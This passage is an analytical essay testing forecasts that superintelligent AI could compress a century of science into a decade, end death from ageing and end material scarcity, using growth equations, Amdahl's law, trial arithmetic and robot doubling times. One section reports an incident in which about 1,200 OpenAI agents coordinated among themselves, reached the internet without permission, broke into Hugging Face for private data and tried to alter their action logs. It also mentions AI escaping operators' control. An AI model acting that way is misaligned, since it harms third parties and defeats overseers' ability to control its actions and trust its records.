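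Evans and colleagues also say that people will remain part of the process, but they don't show that the process will need them. If a single model can usefully debate itself, a group of AI agents may be able to supply the different points of view that now come from people.

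## From superintelligence to faster science

The fourth claim of the scenario is that an AI that could outthink every scientist would speed up science enormously, even though it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for instruments to collect data. Two detailed arguments, one from economics and one from biology, both lead to an estimate of about a tenfold speedup, or a century of progress in a decade. The fastest versions of the scenario require a century of progress in one year, which is a hundred times the current pace.

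### The century-in-a-decade calculation

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure technology by how much the economy can produce from the same labour and equipment. That amount rises by about 1.25% a year, which makes it about 3.5 times as high after a century. They ask how much research effort it would take to get the same increase in ten years.

Their equation is the one economists use for AI software, applied to technology in general:

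growth rate of A = constant × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology and S is the total research effort of people and AI. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on Bloom et al.'s study of how ideas get harder to find. λ/β is then about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1, so technology in general would not keep accelerating by itself. Progress would stay fast only while AI kept adding research effort.

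The calculation has two steps. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%. Over a decade, that is another 29-fold increase:

21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

Such a large jump on the first day is unrealistic. If effort grew smoothly, it would have to double about once a year, a roughly thousandfold increase over the decade.

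MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how fast AI could supply this effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. They estimate that the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year.

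They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of the human research workforce, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. The comparison exaggerates the difference. The AI workforce doubles about 80 times as often as the human one, which is still more than enough to support the argument.

Even in their conservative case, the equation gives roughly three centuries of progress in a decade. This case starts when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, and assumes that training runs can't get any bigger and that AI doesn't set off a software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. So the fourth claim doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, although an explosion could make the speed-up start sooner and go further.

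Forethought still features the calculation on its *Our research* page. At least one of its inputs now looks low, since the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to more recent figures. The main uncertainty is whether this kind of research effort, which is all thinking, can also do the work of laboratories.

### Where more intelligence helps

Amodei reaches a similar figure without an equation. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run.

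He then asks how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way a field that is short of something else gains little from cleverer scientists. Amodei lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Animals and chemical reactions take their own time, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
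- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fears have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

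Most of these limits loosen with time. A superintelligence couldn't make a mouse age faster this year, but it might develop a cell test to replace the mouse, or help build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects these limits to slow AI badly at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve 50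 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because we know in hindsight which bacterial oddity was worth studying. Biologists in the 1980s had thousands to choose from, and might have needed many experiments to find the right one. The tenfold figure also holds for biology as a whole only if other advances speed up as much as the major discoveries. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and only they come ten times as often, biology as a whole would progress 5.5 times as fast. Amodei thinks most other advances follow from the major ones, in which case they would speed up too, but perhaps with a delay.

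He is very sceptical of a century of scientific progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, even though the average speed could be the same. This is because he expects an initial delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, while AI designs equipment and waits for the first results. After that, a very large number of projects could go ahead at once.

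Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a follow-up from January 2026, repeats his definition of powerful AI but turns to its dangers.

### The part that doesn't speed up

The tasks left to people limit how fast AI research can go, and slow experiments limit the rest of science in the same way. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If u is the share of the time that doesn't speed up, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then:

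overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/s)

Suppose a five-year research project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting for physical experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the four years shrink to about five months, but the year of waiting remains, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would still take a year, so the speed-up can never exceed fivefold.

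| Share of time that doesn't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | If the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A century of research can therefore fit into a decade only if waiting takes up at most 10% of today's research time, or if AI can shorten the waiting too. Fitting it into a year would require a share of 1% or less.

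MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this problem more leniently. About 70% of research spending goes on labour, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 in the equation and physical inputs, such as equipment, a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to jump 80-fold at first, instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57% a year. That comes to roughly a 7,000-fold increase over the decade. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still a thousand times smaller than the increase in their conservative case.

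But this version of the equation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. In the terms used earlier for researchers and chips, the elasticity of substitution is 1. If it were 0.7, roughly the estimate for US manufacturing, even unlimited thinking could multiply total research effort by only about 17. Progress would be at most eight times as fast as today, and would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

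MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a harsher possibility in a footnote, which they credit to Trammell. AI researchers might first do the work that can be done in parallel, until almost all that remains is experiments that have to happen in order. In a simple model of this, a ten million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. Because the pace would rise steadily over the decade, it would average about seven times today's, giving 70 years of progress instead of 300. The model also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that under these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

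### Ways to cut the waiting

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but a superintelligence would have good reason to shorten it. Suppose the year of waiting in the five-year project consists of twelve one-month experiments, run one after another. If AI can tell that half are unnecessary, six months of waiting remain. If it can also redesign the other six to run two at a time, the waiting falls to three months. With instant thinking, the project would then go 20 times as fast.

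Choosing experiments better is the most promising method, because it uses plentiful AI thinking to save scarce laboratory time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes a smaller-scale version of this, in which AI can compare a hypothesis with far more earlier results than any one scientist could read. But planning only helps when scientists can use existing knowledge to predict roughly what an experiment will show, and the most valuable experiments are often those whose results nobody can predict.

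Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has predicted more than 200 million, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But the program learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment. Where no such data exists, somebody has to do the experiments first. A protein's predicted shape also doesn't fully reveal what the protein does in a living body.

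Robots could also run a laboratory 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. Samples would be handled faster, but the cells in them wouldn't grow any faster. Running more experiments in parallel takes more equipment and materials. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

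MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, the world could get a century's worth of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This may be true of the average, but it doesn't help much with the rest of the scenario, because a century of progress in computer science won't cure a disease if the cure depends on slow experiments in biology.

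### From mathematics to the laboratory

If waiting for physical processes is the main limit, AI should first speed up the fields that need the fewest experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar prediction, based on how easily each field can check its results. Work published in 2026 mostly fits this pattern.

**Mathematics** needs no experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture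 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Volunteers checked it in one day. Several independent programs accepted the proof, and two more confirmed that it proves the right statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

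Understanding the proof will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. So even in mathematics, one part of the process still moves at human speed. Whether this slows progress depends on whether AI or people do the next piece of work, because AI can build on a theorem that no person understands, but people can't learn much from it.

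People also contributed more to some of these results than to others. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

**Theoretical physics** also needs little equipment, but its theories eventually have to match measurements. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research calculations, each taking a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of less than $3. Without internet access, it got 92% right. The problems come from so many specialities that few physicists, if any, could attempt more than a fraction of them.

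Yet AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems in their paper as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an earlier result with known methods. Before that stage, somebody has to propose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. If calculation took 30% of a theorist's time, making it instantaneous would make the work only 1.4 times as fast.

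Results on other tests are mixed. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), twelve models got more than 95% of calculations in quantum field theory right. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what would follow if a theory's assumptions changed. The models solved 49% to 68% of the derivations and, without outside sources, 19% to 74% of the problems with changed assumptions. PHYRD grades the steps of an answer as well as the result, which may partly explain the lower scores. Its models often left out parts of the argument or made conceptual mistakes, which would matter more in open-ended research than in a calculation with a known method.

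**Laboratory science** depends most on the physical world. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is enough to do about 18% more work. The scientists spent most of the saved time on further research.

The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Amdahl's law would predict if AI makes it easier to come up with ideas than to test them. A longer backlog can still be useful, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas does better picking them from a hundred than from twenty, provided it can tell which ones are good.

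Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also notes that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Usage records are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

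Hours saved are only an indirect measure of discovery. A laboratory could write every paper in half the time and learn no more from its experiments than before. Randomly giving some laboratories an AI system and comparing their discoveries with those of laboratories without it would provide better evidence, but only about today's AI, which is much less capable than the AI in the scenario.

Checking AI-generated ideas may come to limit science as much as experiments do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents this checking as the most urgent question for governments and funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer. Science would then be short of physical evidence, ways to choose between ideas, and institutions that people trust to judge the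 results.

### Control and permission

All these estimates assume that AI systems pursue what people want, and that people let them act. Neither is certain.

Chan and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee other AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They describe an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. More capable systems might spread beyond their operators' computers and work against human interests, which in the worst case could lead to human extinction.

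People may also refuse to let AI act, sometimes for good reasons. AI that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Faster science could therefore increase some dangers before it increases protection against them. In the January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

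The two conditions are connected. The less people can find out about what an AI system is doing, the more reason they have to make it wait for approval, and that waiting adds to the part of research that doesn't speed up.

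## Whether faster science could end death from ageing

Medicine has more unavoidable waiting than most fields, because people have to take a new treatment and live with it before anyone knows whether it works. How long they would have to wait depends on which of three goals the scenario has in mind:

- A longer healthy life means that people become frail and ill later, although ageing still kills them.
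- Longevity escape velocity means that medical progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year, so the expected date of death keeps moving further away.
- An indefinite lifespan means that the risk of death no longer rises with age at all.

### What the death rate implies

In recent US life tables, about 0.45% of 50-year-olds die within a year. The figure is roughly 1% at 60, 2% at 70, 5% at 80 and 14% at 90, so from middle age the risk doubles about every eight years.

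Because of this doubling, curing diseases lengthens life less than one might expect. If doctors halved the risk of death at every age, a 78-year-old would have the risk that a 70-year-old has now, and life expectancy would rise by only about eight years. Raising it from today's 79 to 150 would take about nine halvings, or a 500-fold cut in the risk at every age.

Slowing ageing itself does much more. If the risk doubled every 16 years after the age of 30, instead of every eight, people would live to about 110 on average. If it stopped rising, they would live for centuries. About 0.15% of 30-year-old Americans die each year, and at that constant risk a person could expect to live for

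1 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 670 more years

Half of these people would die within about 460 years, and about a fifth would live at least 1,000 more years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the lower risk of death for people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, overdoses, suicide and violence. These risks would remain even if ageing ended. With a 0.15% chance of dying each year, only about one person in three million would survive for 10,000 years.

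### Who would reach escape velocity

Suppose that useful treatments for ageing first appear in 15 years and then add a year and a half to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Maria is 50 today and Peter is 80.

At current death rates, Maria has about an 87% chance of living to 65, when she could expect to live another 19 years. Each year after that, she uses up one year and the treatments add one and a half, so at 75 she can expect 24 more years, twice as many as a 75-year-old has now. Peter has only about a 15% chance of living to 95. If he does, he can expect about three more years when the treatments arrive, and he could easily die before they help him much.

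If medicine stopped improving when Maria was 80, her expected remaining years would start to fall again, unless the treatments she already had could keep her risk of death steady.

### What ageing is and how people might treat it

Evolution explains why animals age. Natural selection does little to remove a harmful gene whose effects appear only after most animals have bred or died of something else. Doctors can't learn from this what goes wrong inside an old body, and biologists disagree about that.

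Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who has promoted the idea of escape velocity since 2004, thinks ageing is an accumulation of damage. Mutations build up, proteins clump together, and worn-out cells stay in the body and harm their neighbours. He wants to repair each kind of damage every so often. Other biologists blame growth processes that are useful in youth but keep running too strongly later, and would rather slow them with drugs.

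The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair thinks that ageing is largely a loss of information. According to Griffin's (2026) summary of the theory in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, a cell's DNA stays mostly intact, but the chemical marks that tell the cell which genes to use become blurred, so a nerve cell gradually stops working like a young nerve cell.

If Sinclair is right, one kind of treatment might reverse much of ageing. If de Grey is right, medicine would need a separate repair for each kind of damage, and people would still die of any kind it couldn't repair.

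All three approaches have had some success in mice. Rapamycin, a drug that dampens a growth pathway, lengthened their lives by roughly a tenth, even when the mice first received it late in life. Drugs that kill worn-out cells have made old mice healthier, but one of the first to reach a mid-sized human trial failed in 2020 as a treatment for knee arthritis.

Sinclair's approach, partial reprogramming, is based on work by the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka, who found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Cells taken back that far can form tumours in a living body, so Sinclair's laboratory left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and ran the other three for a short time, to make a cell younger without changing its type. Griffin reports that this restored vision in mice and then in primates. In another experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio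 gave the three genes to very old mice, which then lived about twice as long as untreated ones, a gain of about ten weeks because they were already near the end of their lives.

The first human trial of partial reprogramming started in 2026. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is testing a gene therapy called ER-100 in people with glaucoma or another optic nerve disease. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported the first treatment in June. A doctor injects a virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the patient then takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on.

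The company presented its first results in October. According to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), two of the first three patients showed signs of a better field of vision after 56 days, and none had a serious side effect. All three had received the lowest dose. 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) reports that an independent safety board has let the company triple the dose for the next group. The trial will include at most 18 people, and Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* lists a follow-up period of up to five years.

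It is too early to say that the treatment works. Results on vision tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice, so two improvements out of three could easily have happened without the treatment. The eye is also an unusually easy place to start, because it is small and doctors can see into it. To treat a whole body, they would have to reach trillions of cells with the right dose, and a cell that went back too far could start a cancer.

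### How far AI-designed drugs have got

AI has already shortened the early part of drug development. The best example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick the protein to target, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* puts the time from the start of the project to the first human test at 30 months.

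Testing has taken longer. Insilico began giving the drug to healthy volunteers in early 2022, and the largest trial so far had only 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned these patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully. Patients on the highest daily dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3.

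With about 18 patients in each group, these averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a plausible range for the placebo group from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. Ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for the same disease, had also looked promising in a small 12-week trial. Its makers then tested it in 1,306 patients, found that it didn't help, and stopped in 2021.

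A larger trial of rentosertib began in mid-2026. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that it will compare the drug with a placebo over a year in 320 patients at 47 centres in China. If the trial succeeds, it will show that AI can find a useful drug for a lung disease, which is still far from finding a treatment for ageing.

Insilico also looked for an effect on ageing itself, using "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age, here from proteins in the blood. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the company measured 2,841 proteins in 42 of the 71 patients and ran the results through six clocks. All six pointed to a younger biological age. But these patients had a serious disease, and a drug that eased it could change the proteins in their blood without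 slowing ageing anywhere else.

Other AI-designed drugs have had mixed results. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few have reached human trials. These have done better than ordinary drugs in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics dropped a drug for the nerve disease ALS after an early trial. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that two companies found with the help of computer simulation, did well in two large trials in 2025.

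### Forecasts of much longer lives

Kurzweil gives the earliest date for escape velocity. In 2024 he predicted that the most diligent and well-informed people would reach it around 2030. He expects AI to simulate biology well enough to test treatments in hours, and tiny robots to later repair the body from inside. As of late 2026, no treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people, and regulators still require human trials, so 2030 looks much too early.

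De Grey argues that partial treatments could be enough at first. If they repaired enough damage to give a 60-year-old another 30 years, scientists would have that time to develop better ones, and the same person could benefit again. In 2004 he wrote that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be 82, with perhaps eight years left. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that by 2036 treatments would be improving fast enough to keep people ahead of ageing, a point known as escape velocity.

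In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and double the human lifespan to about 150 in that time. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, that some drugs make rats live 25–50% longer, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles are good evidence that biology allows long lives, but the 20th century is a poor guide because much of its gain came from preventing deaths among infants and children, which can't be repeated. Amodei guesses that the field most needs a reliable measure of ageing that would let researchers see quickly whether a treatment works.

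Bostrom's paper asks what the prospect of long life implies for when to launch superintelligence. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful launch would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom adds the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, his models often favour developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before launch.

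The calculation assumes that the treatments arrive at once, but a delay makes little difference to the average. In Bostrom's simple model, people face the same risk of death every year before the treatments arrive, so about 69% would survive a 15-year wait, and the limit would fall only from 97% to 96%. The delay would matter a great deal to Peter, though. The result depends far more on whether superintelligence could bring ageing under control at all, which Bostrom assumes. He also leaves out the future generations who would never exist if there were a catastrophe. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, a critic who thinks AI may kill him before he is 65, calls this kind of argument for going faster "abhorrent".

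### The slowdown in life expectancy

The best-known case against radical life extension comes from S. Jay Olshansky, who studies the limits of human life expectancy. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in countries with some of the world's longest-lived people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) reports that average life expectancy rose in that time but maximum lifespan did not. The average rose by about 6.5 years, or a little over a fifth of a year each year, and escape velocity requires progress about five times as fast.

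Peter Attia MD's *Lifespan extension* describes deaths crowding into a narrower range of ages as more people survive to old age. The doubling of the risk of death every eight years predicts this, because an 85-year-old whom doctors save from a heart attack often develops cancer or dementia soon after. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, Olshansky and his colleagues think that at most 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100. Olshansky correctly predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would soon slow.

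However, the paper makes an exception for treatments that substantially slow ageing itself. Superintelligence would have to produce such treatments to end death from ageing, so the paper doesn't rule the scenario out. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* similarly replies that past gains came from treating age-related diseases one at a time, while treatments aimed at the causes of ageing have barely reached patients.

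That reply is correct, since a trend in one kind of medicine doesn't limit what another kind can achieve. But it shows only that faster gains are possible. Olshansky's figures are still good evidence that better treatment of heart disease and cancer won't bring escape velocity, so anyone who predicts it needs a reason to expect a new kind of medicine.

### From discovery to treatment

Bilodeau cites a figure of up to 15 years to develop a drug. The table breaks a slightly quicker case into steps. In the second column of times, AI finds the drug instantly but people test it as they do now, and in the last, companies and regulators also speed up everything they reasonably can. The times are rough guesses for a drug that succeeds at the first attempt.

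| Step | Today | Instant discovery | Faster testing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | 4 years | None | None |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| First human safety trial | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Trials of whether it works | 5 years | 5 years | 18 months |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | 3 months |
| Total | 12.5 years | 8.5 years | 2.75 years |

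So instant discovery alone saves only about a third of the time. Even the fastest scenario in the table takes almost three years, so ending death from ageing within months of superintelligence is close to impossible unless people take untested treatments. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. A superintelligence might choose better ones, and companies could test many at once, but if the first treatments only partly worked, scientists would need further rounds.

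Much of the time in today's trials is spent finding patients. One trial of another lung-fibrosis drug, listed by Syfrah (2025), will take just over three years to collect its main results, although it follows each patient for only one year. More centres and more money could speed up recruitment. Companies can also run trials in parallel. *Bexotegrast for Treatment of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Wuyts, 2026) describes a trial that was to start enrolling patients for its final phase before the middle phase had finished. But this means more people take the drug before anyone has seen the earlier results. The company stopped this trial in 2025 because of safety concerns.

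In 2020, companies developed vaccines against Covid-19 in about eleven months by overlapping the steps in this way. But the virus was spreading fast, so within a few months enough unvaccinated volunteers had fallen ill to show that the vaccines worked. Ageing is much slower, so trials of treatments for it would take longer to show whether they worked.

If a treatment completely stopped ageing in 70-year-olds, their yearly risk of death would stay at 2.1%. Over five years, about 10% would die, compared with 12.3% of untreated people. Researchers would need about 5,600 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of evidence. A one-year trial would need roughly 750,000, because untreated people age so little in a year.

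A treatment that reversed ageing would be far easier to test. If it gave 70-year-olds the same risk of dying as 54-year-olds, it would cut their deaths by three quarters straight away, and a one-year trial with about 1,600 volunteers would probably detect the effect. How quickly science could end death from ageing therefore depends heavily on whether it can make old bodies younger or only keep them from getting older.

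Ageing clocks could shorten the tests if they were reliable, because researchers could measure a change within weeks instead of waiting to count deaths. *Translating cellular aging clocks into disease risk prediction* (2026) describes clocks that already predict disease and death up to 15 years ahead from proteins in the blood. But a clock that predicts death may still be a poor test of a treatment, because the treatment could change the clock's reading without extending life, just as dyeing grey hair hides a sign of age without making anyone live longer.

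To find out whether an ageing clock can be trusted, researchers have to check whether people live longer when a treatment turns their clocks back. They could start by testing stored blood from old trials of drugs that reduced deaths, which would take months. The results would be weaker evidence that the clock works for a completely new kind of treatment, such as reprogramming, so researchers would still have to follow the first patients for years.

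Simulation has a similar problem. Researchers could use an accurate model of the human body to reject bad drugs before anyone took them, and it might replace many animal tests. But to predict the effects of a new treatment after 20 years, the model would need to be right about processes that nobody has yet observed, and nobody could check the prediction until the 20 years had passed.

Governments could also let people use treatments before the evidence is complete. Since 2025, the US state of Montana has allowed licensed clinics to offer drugs that have passed only the first human safety trial. In the table's fastest column, that would make a treatment available after about a year. Doctors could then keep records on everyone who took it. This would provide evidence sooner, but the evidence would be harder to interpret without a randomly chosen comparison group.

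Whether to take a treatment before its long-term effects are known would depend on a person's age and health. Reprogramming, for example, might cause cancers that take ten years to appear. A 90-year-old, who currently has about a one in seven chance of dying within a year, could reasonably accept that risk, while a healthy 30-year-old would do better to wait for the long-term results.

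## Whether machines could end material scarcity

A treatment for ageing would reach most people only if factories could make enough of it cheaply. The scenario's last claim is that machines could do this for nearly everything people need. Post-scarcity means that most goods and services cost very little and take almost no human labour to produce, even if some things are still rare and not everything is free. People could then have comfortable homes, good food, transport and medical care without working for them.

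Fast growth alone isn't enough to end material scarcity. An economy could double every year while putting nearly all its output into new factories, leaving people no better off for the time being. Even if machines made enough for everyone, a few people could own the machines and keep the output.

Cheap digital services aren't enough to end material scarcity either. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, the same rate as since 1870.

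One rough target is to give everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American, which Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* would take more than ten times today's physical output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible future in which everyone lives in a way that today's billionaires would envy. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten.

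### Machines that build machines

The supply of workers has always limited how fast economies grow, because nobody can manufacture workers the way they manufacture machines. In the scenario, AI takes over mental work, robots take over physical work, and the robots and their factories then make more robots and factories.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this process into three stages. In the first, AI does the planning and people do the physical work, perhaps wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and companies three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs, which together would raise output about tenfold. That looks too high. The best companies do well partly because they employ the best workers, so the estimate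 counts some of the gain twice. Faster workers would also need more materials, such as twice as many bricks for a bricklayer who works twice as fast.

In the next stage, robots would do the physical work too. A network of factories would make all the parts and machines needed for another such network, though no single robot would build a copy of itself. In the last stage, molecule-sized machines would do the building. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do, but nobody has made a molecular machine that can build whatever its owner wants.

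In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that AI has to discover each software improvement, and discoveries get harder, whereas robots can build a second factory just like the first. As Binder points out, an economy that can make its own workers doesn't need new ideas to grow.

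### How long a doubling takes

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it. One method starts with US manufacturers in 2022, which used buildings and equipment worth about 2.1 times the value they added that year. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast, reducing the estimate to a year or less.

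The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. New factories would add to the cost, especially if companies built them in a hurry, while AI would save on human planning and supervision. Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. This method is weaker because the robot's work would be worth less than $240,000 once millions of other robots could do it.

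They call their analysis a rough research note, and it isn't fully consistent. The main text gives an initial doubling time of around a year, but the estimate in an appendix is probably "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Binder makes a more careful calculation using US government records of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He works out how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into expansion. It would double in about a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction time. He assumes no new technology, so the true rate could be higher.

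The doubling time could also shrink as companies got better at making robots. In other industries, output has usually had to double several times before costs halved. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take.

| Doubling time halves | Starting at 3 years | Starting at 1 year | Starting at 1 month |
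|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| After every 5 doublings | 22.5 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 months |
| After every 3 doublings | 16 years | 5.4 years | 5.4 months |
| After every doubling | 6 years | 2 years | 2 months |

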